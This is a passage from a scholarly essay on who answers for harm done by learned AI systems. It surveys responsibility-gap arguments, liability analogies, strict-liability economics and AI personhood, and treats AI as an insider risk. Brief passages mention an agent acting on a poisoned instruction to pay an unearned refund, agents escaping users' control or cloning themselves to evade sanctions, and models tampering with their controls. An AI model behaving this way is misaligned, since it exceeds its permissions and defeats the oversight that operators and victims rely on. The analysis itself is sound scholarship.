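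The lift is a weaker example than it looks. Suppose that stranding one passenger for 30 minutes saves 100 others 20 seconds each. The others gain about 33 minutes in total, so a lift that minimises total waiting time would strand the passenger even if an engineer had written every line of its program. The fault would lie in an objective that sets no limit on any one person's wait. If the wait was instead a mistake made while learning by trial and error, the manufacturer had chosen a method that cannot work without mistakes. In both cases the manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

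In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. But the concession weakens his argument considerably, because the manufacturer can warn in the manual that the lifts will occasionally leave somebody waiting a long time while they adapt, even though it cannot predict whom or when. On his own account of manuals, an operator who reads this warning and switches the lifts on has accepted responsibility for waits of that kind.

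Matthias does not think statistical knowledge helps. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But manufacturers of ordinary goods have no such guarantee either. On his figures, a company that installs 10,000 lifts should expect about 300 to do worse. It can't tell in advance which ones, but it can find out how badly such lifts behave and decide whether to sell its lifts at all.

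### From written code to learning in operation

Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. The programmer starts as a coder and ends up as a "creator of software organisms".

| Technique | What the programmer still decides | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Every statement | Read the program and correct it |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules | The facts and rules, but not the order in which the program uses them | Read the facts and rules and correct them |
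| Neural network after training | The network's structure, its inputs and outputs and what they mean | Try test inputs and observe the outputs |
| Network that learns in operation | The structure and the method of learning | Tests give an incomplete picture, because the network keeps changing |
| Genetic programming, in which programs vary and compete and the best survive | Almost nothing about the finished program | The programmer does not know the code and cannot check it for errors |
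| Agent that acts far from its maker | As for whichever technique it uses | The maker may learn of a fault only much later |

As the programmer's influence shrinks, that of the machine's surroundings grows, including the influence of what may be a very large number of users.

Matthias idealises ordinary programming, the top row of this table. He writes that the programmer controls the machine "in every single detail", but large programs written entirely by people also do things that none of their writers expected. The table also leaves out the limits people can place around a learned part, such as the bank's cap on what a booking agent may spend. Such limits may let a designer control what the machine can do even after losing control over the rule inside it.

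### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a related argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the officer who ordered the machine's use and the machine itself, and finds none of these answers satisfactory.

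Unpredictability matters less to Sparrow than it does to Matthias. Sparrow thinks a weapon that only finds its own way to a target raises the same ethical questions as any other long-range weapon. He is concerned with machines that act on their own ends. He argues that to the extent an agent's actions come from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for them. Yet he expects even very advanced machines to fall into a "grey area" between mechanisms and full moral agents, since it is hard to see how anyone could hold them responsible. Such a machine would be independent enough that the people around it were not responsible for its actions, but it could not be held responsible either.

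Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is not a realistic option. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war. In his view, a war can be just only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths in it, and killing enemies without meeting this condition treats them like vermin. He allows for the occasional accident, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody who can answer for its casualties, and he counts anti-personnel mines among such weapons. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the rising speed of battle to force that person out of the decision.

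Sparrow's claim that an agent's own ends excuse everyone else is open to doubt. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. The child acts on their own ends, yet most people would blame the officer. If the machine has no ends of its own, as Johnson holds, Sparrow's principle does not apply to it. Sparrow's conclusion also counts against the idea of a gap. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for its killings, then an officer who knowingly deploys such a weapon does wrong and can be blamed for deploying it.

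### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow mainly ask who is to blame after a harm. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this is only one of at least four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | An avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
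| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that decides with the help of a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager who looks only at the technical benefits of a product |

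They do not think that learning created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms that are hard to blame on any one person. A partly automated car involves its driver, its maker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose data improve the system, and several public agencies. Learning makes the behaviour of this arrangement harder to predict and explain. The public accountability gap has more to do with how work is organised. Case managers who met citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to programmers and data analysts, some of them employed by private contractors, whose work the public seldom sees.

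Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see several problems with a culpability gap. People who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and a frustrated public may look for a scapegoat.

Of the four gaps, only the culpability gap is a case in which nobody deserves blame, and people may well be to blame for the failings described by the other three. If a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis because she relied on software, either she or her hospital chose to rely on it. If the designer of the heating controller never thought about frost, that is a gap in active responsibility and a reason to blame the designer for the burst pipe. The longer list therefore shows that AI can weaken responsibility in more ways than Matthias described, but it adds little to his claim that nobody can fairly answer for the result.

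### Knowingly taking a risk

One reply to Matthias is that people indeed cannot control a learning machine while it runs, but are to blame for deciding to run it. The handbook chapter compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but knew that a seizure was possible, was able to weigh that risk, and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, though not which ones or when. This reply contradicts the fifth step of Matthias's argument, because it treats control over the decision to use the machine as enough for blame.

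Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree about the commander. They would also blame a car company's manager, or the head of a road safety agency, for allowing a car onto public roads knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers developing the technology, who have less say in such decisions.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a danger does not make a person responsible for it. Someone who goes on holiday knows that muggings happen, but is not responsible for being mugged. The traveller's case is different because he endangers only himself and there is a mugger to blame. Still, the objection shows that the reply must also require that the risk was unreasonable to impose on other people. If medication had prevented the driver's seizures for ten years and a doctor had approved the driving,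 we would probably call the crash bad luck. A hospital is in much the same position if it uses a carefully tested diagnostic model that is more accurate than its doctors, and the model misses a tumour.

The reply therefore does not cover harm that results from a reasonable risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that the philosophers Simpson and Müller accept this result. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and people tolerate this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and minimise the risk to each person affected.

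Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges, which is the very point in dispute. They also object to leaving the standard to technical experts, and point out that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying on doctors' opinions alone. Their first objection is more serious, because no one can judge whether a designer was careless or unlucky without knowing what careful testing of a learned model involves.

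Others doubt that a remaining gap would matter. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke list Königs and Tigard among the "trivialisers" of the problem. Königs, writing in 2022, finds it unclear when such gaps occur and why they would be morally important. Tigard denies that our flexible practices of holding people responsible leave any moral gap. The handbook chapter adds that blame mainly serves to prevent a repetition and affirm the victim's dignity, and that both can sometimes be achieved without it. For example, a programmer can correct the fault, and a funeral can honour the dead. But the prospect of blame also makes people more careful before the first accident, which a later repair cannot do.

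The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often this happens depends on how broadly we describe the harm. Matthias imagines a version of the robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Its maker may not have foreseen the galloping, but any toy company can foresee that a machine running around a flat might hit a child, and can limit the machine's speed.

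### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some writers would fill the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating. They add that the proposal would not work for self-driving cars, because most of their users do not hold high office.

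In their own proposal, people may act freely in society only if they can respect the same freedom in others and take the blame if they violate it. Machines cannot do this, so they have no right of their own to act. A machine acts on a right lent by its user, who answers for what it does.

Both proposals are closer to strict liability than to blame. They settle who will have to answer for an accident before it happens, which is useful to victims, but they don't show that this person deserves blame. A user who chose a well-tested car and followed every instruction has not acted any worse by lending it a right.

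### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather prevent gaps than assign blame after they appear. They use an account of "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations:

- **Tracking.** The arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
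- **Tracing.** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible, and is able to live up to that role.

Control in this sense does not require anyone to steer. A driverless car on a reserved lane with readable signs might meet both conditions without a supervisor. Having a supervisor also does not guarantee control, since somebody can be "in the loop" without being able to influence or understand the system (Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*).

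For the heating controller, tracking means that the heat comes on when the pipes are close to freezing, because the householder cares more about the pipes than about a few pence of electricity. The fixed minimum temperature would ensure this. Tracing might mean that the installer knows the controller's training included no frost, and that dealing with this is the installer's job.

Ratti gives the example of a neural network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information in the images. It may be highly accurate, but tracking fails because the network does not respond to anything a doctor would count as a reason. Scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate. But Ratti treats control as a matter of degree and argues that scientists keep control over other important parts of a machine-learning system.

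The two conditions help people build systems for which somebody can fairly be held responsible, but they do not determine whom to blame when a system fails to meet them. If a company sells a machine that nobody understands well enough, we can either blame the company for selling it, which repeats the risk-taking reply, or blame nobody.

It is also unclear how much knowledge tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people can sometimes answer for an opaque system if they know its limitations, including its opacity. A commander who knows only that a weapon is unpredictable might then know enough. This knowledge is a good reason to blame the commander for using the weapon, but it hardly gives the commander control over it.

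### Fixed weights and lasting memory

Many learned models, like the home-heating policy in the first section, stop learning before anyone uses them, so Matthias's third step does not apply to them. He says that people can discover what a trained network does by giving it test inputs. His stronger claim, that even these indirect tests cannot fully check a machine, concerns machines that keep changing.

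One of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, does not depend on learning during operation. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if people knew about this limitation beforehand. That may be right, but the reason is that the designers foresaw the errors and chose the less harmful kind.

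For fixed models, then, the argument has to depend on how hard they are to test. The manufacturer of a fixed heating policy can list in its manual the weather and the types of house in which the policy passed its tests. Matthias's division of blame then works as before, with the operator responsible for using the policy outside those conditions and the manufacturer responsible if it fails within them. It is harder to write such a manual for a language model, because its maker's tests may cover only a small part of what users will do with it. The gap view has some force here, to the extent that people still cannot say what the model will do even after good testing.

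An agent with a lasting memory brings back part of the original problem. Suppose the travel company's booking agent keeps notes from one task to the next. A customer in a hurry accepts a non-refundable fare, the agent records that customers prefer cheap tickets, and it then books non-refundable fares for everyone. Its weights have not changed, but it is no longer quite the agent the developer tested. The learning vehicle on Mars in Matthias's own example works in much the same way. It stores pictures of the ground with a note of how hard each stretch was to cross, and consults them when it meets similar ground.

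Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that people have meaningful control over learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that may not demonstrably track the reasons of their designers and users.

But notes are easier to control than weights. If the agent keeps them in ordinary language, the company can read them, delete them, or start each customer with an empty file. They are like the stored facts of an expert system, which Matthias thought people could always inspect and correct. The company still cannot predict exactly what the model will do with a note it has read. But if it lets notes accumulate for months without reading any, it has given up a form of control it had.

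### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace the philosophical argument with a proof. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They require a legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Only those whose actions affect the outcome receive a share.
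2. **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew when they did it.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share is larger than some fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. Each AI agent has a degree of autonomy between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying a measure of how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest degree of autonomy among the AI agents in the loop and n the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that when only the loop's members affect an outcome, no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − A. By the second axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − A, so the shares total at most n(1 − A). If A is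 greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is below 1 and the fourth axiom fails.

For a loop of three, the limit on A is two thirds. In the trading firm example, A is 0.621, so the shares can total at most 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, just enough to cover all the responsibility. If A rises to 0.7, the shares can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The second and fourth axioms conflict even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, and does so. The second axiom limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 1%. Even if a pedestrian could take another 1%, 98% would be left over. But the driver is plainly to blame. Foreseeability in law and ethics requires that a person could have seen such a harm coming, not that it was likely.

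Tibebu and Shemtaga base the second axiom partly on a legal idea that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That probability differs from the one in the axiom. For the drunk driver, the probability of having caused the harm is close to 1, because the death has already happened and the car caused it.

They also say that a legitimate division always exists below the limit. Their proof requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1, which they derive from the principle that the contributing causes account for all of the responsibility. But that principle does not concern how likely an outcome was, and for a rare accident the probabilities add up to much less than 1. They checked the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, and every group fell on the predicted side of the limit. This confirms that their program follows their formulas,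 and they do not present it as evidence about real systems.

The claim that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A is also mistaken for common outcomes. Suppose a trading loop makes at least one trade on 99 days out of 100, whatever its members privately believe. Every member can predict a trade with a probability of 0.99, although the claimed limit is 0.1 when A is 0.9. The proof limits how much a member's information can reduce uncertainty about the outcome, but then treats this as a limit on the probability itself. The proof therefore fails for common outcomes, and the axioms conflict for rare ones whether or not a machine is involved.

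Completeness is also a strong demand. Matthias's lost Mars vehicle violates it, since he thinks nobody was responsible, and so does any pure accident. Nor do shares have to add up to 1 when several people are to blame, since two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves report that the impossibility disappears if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

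The model also leaves out the people whose responsibility is most in dispute. Tibebu and Shemtaga define the critical outcomes so that nobody outside the loop has any effect on them, so the first axiom gives outsiders no share of the responsibility. Their hospital example has five physicians and three AI systems, but no developer who trained the systems and no manager who decided to use them. The AI systems can receive shares, but a developer who chose poor training data for the diagnostic system would receive none of the blame for a patient's death, because the model takes the system's behaviour as given.

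## The view that special rules are needed, modelled on animals, employees or agents

Holders of the instrument view and the gap view mostly agree that people are responsible for a machine to the extent that they controlled it or could foresee what it would do. They disagree about how far that control and foresight extend to learned models. A third group of writers would base the duty to pay for harm on something other than control or foresight. They look for rules for learned models in how courts have for centuries treated animals and people that act without detailed instructions. For example, a farmer pays for damage by a bull he did not direct, and a shop pays when an assistant ignores her training and injures a customer.

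Not everyone who favours special rules expects to find a single rule. Cofone (2018) places robots and AI agents on a continuum between tools and people, and would choose the closest analogy for each by its emergence, embodiment and social valence. Roughly, emergence is how far its behaviour goes beyond what people programmed, embodiment is whether it acts physically, and social valence is how far people respond to it as they would to a person. On this approach, a heating controller and a booking agent might need different rules.

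### The keeper of a dangerous animal

The traditional common law treats wild and domestic animals differently. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, Farmer Jones's pet wolf escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones must pay for them even if the wolf had always been tame. A dog's keeper is traditionally liable without being at fault only if he knew that this dog was inclined to do such harm.

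The rule about wolves makes Jones liable because he chose to keep one. He exposed his neighbours to an unusual risk for his own benefit, and he is the person who can build a better fence. He is liable even if he could not have predicted the escape. Applied to learned models, this rule reverses Matthias's argument. Matthias excuses the lift manufacturer because nobody could predict what the lift would do, but under the wolf rule unpredictability is a reason to hold the keeper liable.

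A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, extends the rule for farm animals to anyone who deploys a model, including a company that uses an open-source one. Nichols compares AI to dogs, which are also non-human intelligences that work for people. The choice of animal matters because someone injured by a wolf has a much easier legal case than someone injured by a dog.

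England's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species strictly liable for the damage it does. A species counts as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. For other species, the keeper is strictly liable broadly when the harm came from an unusual trait of the animal that the keeper knew about. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the Act as a model for AI agents that escape their users' control. He points out that a new agent has no known history of doing harm, so a rule based on what the keeper knew would rarely help its first victim.

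This problem is smaller for models with fixed weights than for dogs. Every copy of the heating controller has the same weights, so a burst pipe in one house is a warning about all the others, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about the dog next door. But the designer, who receives reports from thousands of houses, learns of the danger, while the householder who keeps the controller may never hear about it.

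The animal analogy is weakest on the responsibility of designers. Nobody designed the wolf, so the law of animals has a rule for keepers but none for designers. Applied to a learned model, the keeper rule would most naturally fall on the operator. If a householder must pay when his pipe bursts and water ruins the flat below, he has a reason to buy a better controller, but he can't tell which one is better. People also know from long experience how wolves behave and how high a fence must be to contain them, but they lack that experience with a new model.

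### The employer

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), and *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2021) applies it to AI. The usual grounds are that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it, and can better afford to pay. Suppose the travel company's booking agent charges a customer for a trip he cancelled. If a clerk had done this, the customer could claim from the company without investigating how it trained the clerk. It would be strange if he lost that claim because the company had replaced the clerk with a program.

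*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an organisation uses an AI agent to handle grievances. The agent stays within the scope its operator configured, but it acts on a "poisoned" instruction, pays a refund to someone who is not entitled to it, and closes a file that should have stayed open. Employers' liability depends on control over how the work is done as well as its result. The organisation has this control over a program that calls one fixed function, but the analogy with employment fits less well when an agent has discretion over whether, when and in what order to act.

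A business generally does not pay for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides for himself how to do the job. If courts applied the same test of control to machines, a company could reduce its liability by giving its agent more freedom and supervising it less. Supporters of the employer analogy could avoid this result by dropping the test and making the company pay because it profits from the agent. But a company also profits from its delivery vans, so this reason for liability would apply whether or not the agent resembled an employee.

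The analogy with employees also has a gap, because an employer answers for an employee's wrong only if the employee breached a duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an AI agent cannot owe any duty, so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer. Employees also have their own reasons to be careful, because they can lose their jobs or go to prison. The travel company, by contrast, cannot rely on fear of replacement to make its agent careful.

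### The parent

Parents are liable on narrower grounds, based on their duty to look after a child who is too young to be held responsible. In common-law countries, a victim usually has to show that the parents were careless, for example by leaving an air rifle where a child could reach it. In Germany, parents must show that they supervised the child properly, and French law can make them pay even if they were not at fault.

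Hilbert compares training to an upbringing. The comparison fits a company that trains a model and then runs it as a service, because the same people shape the model's behaviour and later supervise it. But parents do not choose a child's nature or sell copies of the child, and they cannot keep the child switched off until it is safe. The law is lenient with parents partly because society wants people to have children and because children need some freedom to make mistakes. Neither reason applies to a company releasing a product.

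Parental responsibility also ends when children grow up and become responsible for what they do. A learned model never becomes able to pay compensation or take the blame, so the analogy doesn't help to decide when a designer's responsibility should end.

Taken literally, the animal and employer analogies would usually require the operator to pay, and the parent analogy would require payment from whoever trained and supervised the model. None of them shows how to divide the cost between designer and operator. The wolf's keeper and the employer both pay even if they took every precaution. Economists defend this rule without relying on any analogy.

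### What strict liability changes

Suppose a company trains a model and runs it as a service, so it is both designer and operator. The model has a 1% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm to other people, and precautions costing $5,000 would reduce that chance to 0.2%. Without the precautions, the expected harm is $10,000. With them, the expected harm is $2,000, and adding their cost brings the total to $7,000. The precautions are worth taking because they save society an expected $3,000.

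Whether the company takes precautions depends on the damages it expects to pay itself. Under a negligence rule, it does not have to pay if it took good precautions. The economic analysis *Liability for Robots* notes that strict liability applies whether or not the company took them.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without precautions | Expected cost with precautions | Cheaper choice for the company |
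|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 5,000 | Skip them |
| Negligence, and the court can observe care | 10,000 | 5,000 | Take them |
| Negligence, and the court cannot observe care | 0 | 5,000 | Skip them |
| Strict liability | 10,000 | 7,000 | Take them |

In the third row, the victim can never prove carelessness. If the victim can prove it with probability q, skipping the precautions costs the company 10,000 × q on average, so the company takes them only if q is above one half. For a learned model, whether the designer was careful depends partly on how long it tested the model in simulated frost and which trained versions it rejected, and a court may find these facts hard to establish years later. Under strict liability the court doesn't need them, although the victim must still prove that the model caused the harm.

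Strict liability also affects whether the company deploys the model at all. Suppose deployment brings a benefit of only 6,000, all of which goes to the company. Even with precautions, society loses 1,000, because the precautions cost 5,000 and the remaining expected harm is 2,000. Under a negligence rule with a well-informed court, a careful company pays only for the precautions, so it deploys the model and makes a profit of 1,000 while other people bear the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would also have to pay for the harm and would lose 1,000, so it doesn't deploy the model. Courts applying a negligence rule consider how carefully a company ran the model, but seldom whether the model was worth running.

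A common objection to strict liability is that it deters innovation. The same figures can support this objection if the model also brings 6,000 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it, such as other researchers who learn from it. Society would then gain 5,000 from careful deployment, but the company would not deploy, because its own benefit is still 6,000 and its expected cost under strict liability is still 7,000. A negligence rule would give a better result in this case. The objection depends on how much of the benefit goes to others, and it is weaker if the company can charge them.

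Another objection is that some companies cannot pay. A company whose assets, A, are less than the harm can lose at most A. Under strict liability, its expected cost is 0.01 × A without precautions and 5,000 + 0.002 × A with them, so the precautions are worthwhile to it only if A is above 625,000. A start-up with 500,000 saves money by skipping them. It would also deploy the model for the benefit of 6,000, because it expects to pay only 5,000, even though society would lose 4,000.

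Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. If the insurer can check whether the start-up takes precautions, it can charge about 2,000 with them and 10,000 without, and the start-up will take them. If it cannot check, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the start-up will skip them. Insurance therefore encourages care only if somebody can observe it, yet the difficulty of observing care was a main reason for strict liability. An insurer does have an advantage over a court, because it can demand an audit before it sells the policy. *Liability for Robots* mentions another possibility, from Hay and Spier (2005), in which the manufacturer pays if the user who caused the harm is insolvent.

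Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance all fail to resolve the problems of AI-based robots adequately. The figures support this to the extent that each rule fails under some conditions. But those conditions, such as care that is hard to observe, benefits that go to outsiders and companies that can't pay damages, also occur with chemicals and dams. If learned models need strict liability, it is because their makers' care is unusually hard to observe or because the risks to others are unusually large.

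### Standards for agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. For instance, an American politician who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose somebody asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and the model invents three. If the model has no intentions, the politician cannot prove malice and so cannot win.

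Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this kind of immunity. The law can ascribe an intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intentions and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Courts already do both with people and companies. Under an objective standard, for example, a driver who honestly believed he was being careful is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

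Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect human liberty. The actual malice rule exists because the fear of a lawsuit might stop people from speaking about public affairs. They are right that a program has no liberty to protect and does not fall silent out of fear, but the company that runs it can fear lawsuits, and might make the model refuse every question about a politician's record. Ayres and Balkin also consider listeners' rights, but think these do not justify a subjective standard for programs. For defamation they prefer a negligence rule, partly because they want the law to adapt without deterring useful innovation.

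Under this rule, the designers of a language model would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test for the risk and keep updating the system. Warning users would not excuse careless design. A user who publishes the result remains subject to ordinary defamation law, and one who wrote the prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure counts as having acted with actual malice.

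Their proposal contains two different tests, though. They say people should generally not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one, which suggests judging what the machine did as if a person had done it. For defamation, however, they say the right comparison is a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist, which means judging how people designed the model. The two tests can give different results. A caretaker who turned off the heating on a freezing night would be careless, so if a controller did the same, somebody would have to pay for the burst pipe under the first test. Under the second, a designer who had tested the controller thoroughly in frost might owe nothing, and the householder would have less protection than with a human caretaker.

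The first test is the more promising basis for a special rule. It works like an employer's liability but does not require the machine to owe a duty or the operator to control each step. It is also narrower than strict liability, because nobody would pay damages if a careful person in the machine's place would have failed too. But it is hard to apply to work that no person does, such as adjusting ten thousand heating valves every second.

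Objective standards also limit the defences open to designers. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* warns that developers may call a harm unforeseeable because the particular chain of events was new or obscure, and argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule. They treat the system's legal status as a separate question. In their view, attributing conduct in this way achieves the practical results that other writers expect from legal personhood, without making the machine a legal person.

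### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Companies have long been legal persons, meaning that they can have rights and duties under the law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they cause. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems. It argues that a society can choose which of these to confer, so a court might be able to sanction an AI agent that has no vote and that nobody believes to be conscious.

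Leibo and colleagues take ships as their main precedent. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a series of companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come to court and pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its money or stop its software.

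They consider a simpler rule, under which every agent must have a person or company as its owner or guardian. An owner can sell or destroy the agent, while a guardian manages its affairs for its benefit, as they would for a child. They think either arrangement fails if the owner or guardian dies, disappears or was anonymous from the start. For agents that do have an owner, they suggest a version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with, which limited what the owner could lose. An agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

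In the example of the company and its model, the size of this fund would determine whether the company takes precautions. With a fund of 100,000 and no further liability, the company expects to pay 1,000 without precautions and 5,200 with them, so it skips them. The fund would have to exceed 625,000 for the company to take them.

The case for making ownerless agents persons is also weaker than the comparison with ships suggests. An agent whose owner is hiding is unlikely to register voluntarily. Leibo and colleagues expect the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to agents without valid credentials. But if they can refuse an unregistered agent, they can also refuse one without a living sponsor, which reduces the need to make the agent a person. The strongest remaining case is an agent that many people depend on and that nobody can safely switch off when its owner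 dies.

Sanctions on software are also easy to evade. Unlike a ship, an agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, as Leibo and colleagues accept. Krook adds that the user can open a new chat if the authorities punish one instance of a model, and that punishing the whole model also punishes the instances that did nothing wrong.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raise a more basic objection, arguing that people would use electronic persons as shields against liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, an organisation that several states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed heavily and could not repay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states and lost, because their contracts were with the Council. The paper's authors expect that if robots could be legal persons, people would design them for the activities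 most likely to attract lawsuits. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for what it owes, but they rarely do. A court can still imprison a person who is insolvent, but it would have no further way to penalise a robot that had run out of money.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a form of personhood against this objection. It proposes "A-corps", companies with limited liability through which people would deploy AI agents. Existing rules already hold the owners of such companies liable in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm. If these rules proved too weak, lawmakers could strengthen them, even to the point of making the owners' liability unlimited. But the closer lawmakers came to unlimited liability, the less suing an A-corp would differ from suing its owner, though the A-corp would still provide a useful record of whose agent it is.

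*How to Count AIs* also argues that making a person pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. This overlooks that liability can deter someone from deploying a model at all. The company in the example cannot remove the last 0.2% of risk, but under full strict liability it would not run a model worth only 6,000. If its liability were limited to 100,000, it would run the model without precautions and expect a profit of 5,000, at a cost to society of 4,000.

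### Models as powerful insiders

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, compares models to employees to prevent harm rather than to decide who pays for it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay from October, Nadella (2026) writes that engineers could trace traditional software's behaviour to a specific path in the code, but they cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions, so he concludes that they should treat advanced models as insider risks. He doesn't think the models are necessarily malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker.

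Companies already know how to manage powerful employees. They establish who each one is, limit what they can do and log their actions. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella, speaking in Sydney in November, said every agent and model likewise needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. He also wants the controls kept outside the model, so that it cannot tamper with them, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task. Neely adds that a company does not give an analyst signing rights over its treasury account merely because she is brilliant.

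The bank's limit on what the booking agent can spend is a control of this kind. Setting such limits is a duty that operators can carry out without understanding the model's weights. An operator who gave the agent unlimited access to the company's money is at fault for that decision, even if the payment that followed was unpredictable. Comparing the agent to an insider is therefore more useful for assigning blame than comparing it to employees in general, because it directs attention to the permissions, which people choose and can read.

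But the controls that work on staff depend partly on fear of being fired or prosecuted, and on people acting slowly enough for somebody to notice. As Wiener pointed out long ago, a stop switch is little use if the machine acts before anyone can reach it. An agent can empty an account in that time, so operators have to rely mainly on limits set beforehand. Nadella also writes that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility". This is sound advice for operators, but it also suits companies that sell models, as Microsoft does. The designer still knows things about the model that no operator can discover by watching its logs.

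### Delegated judgement

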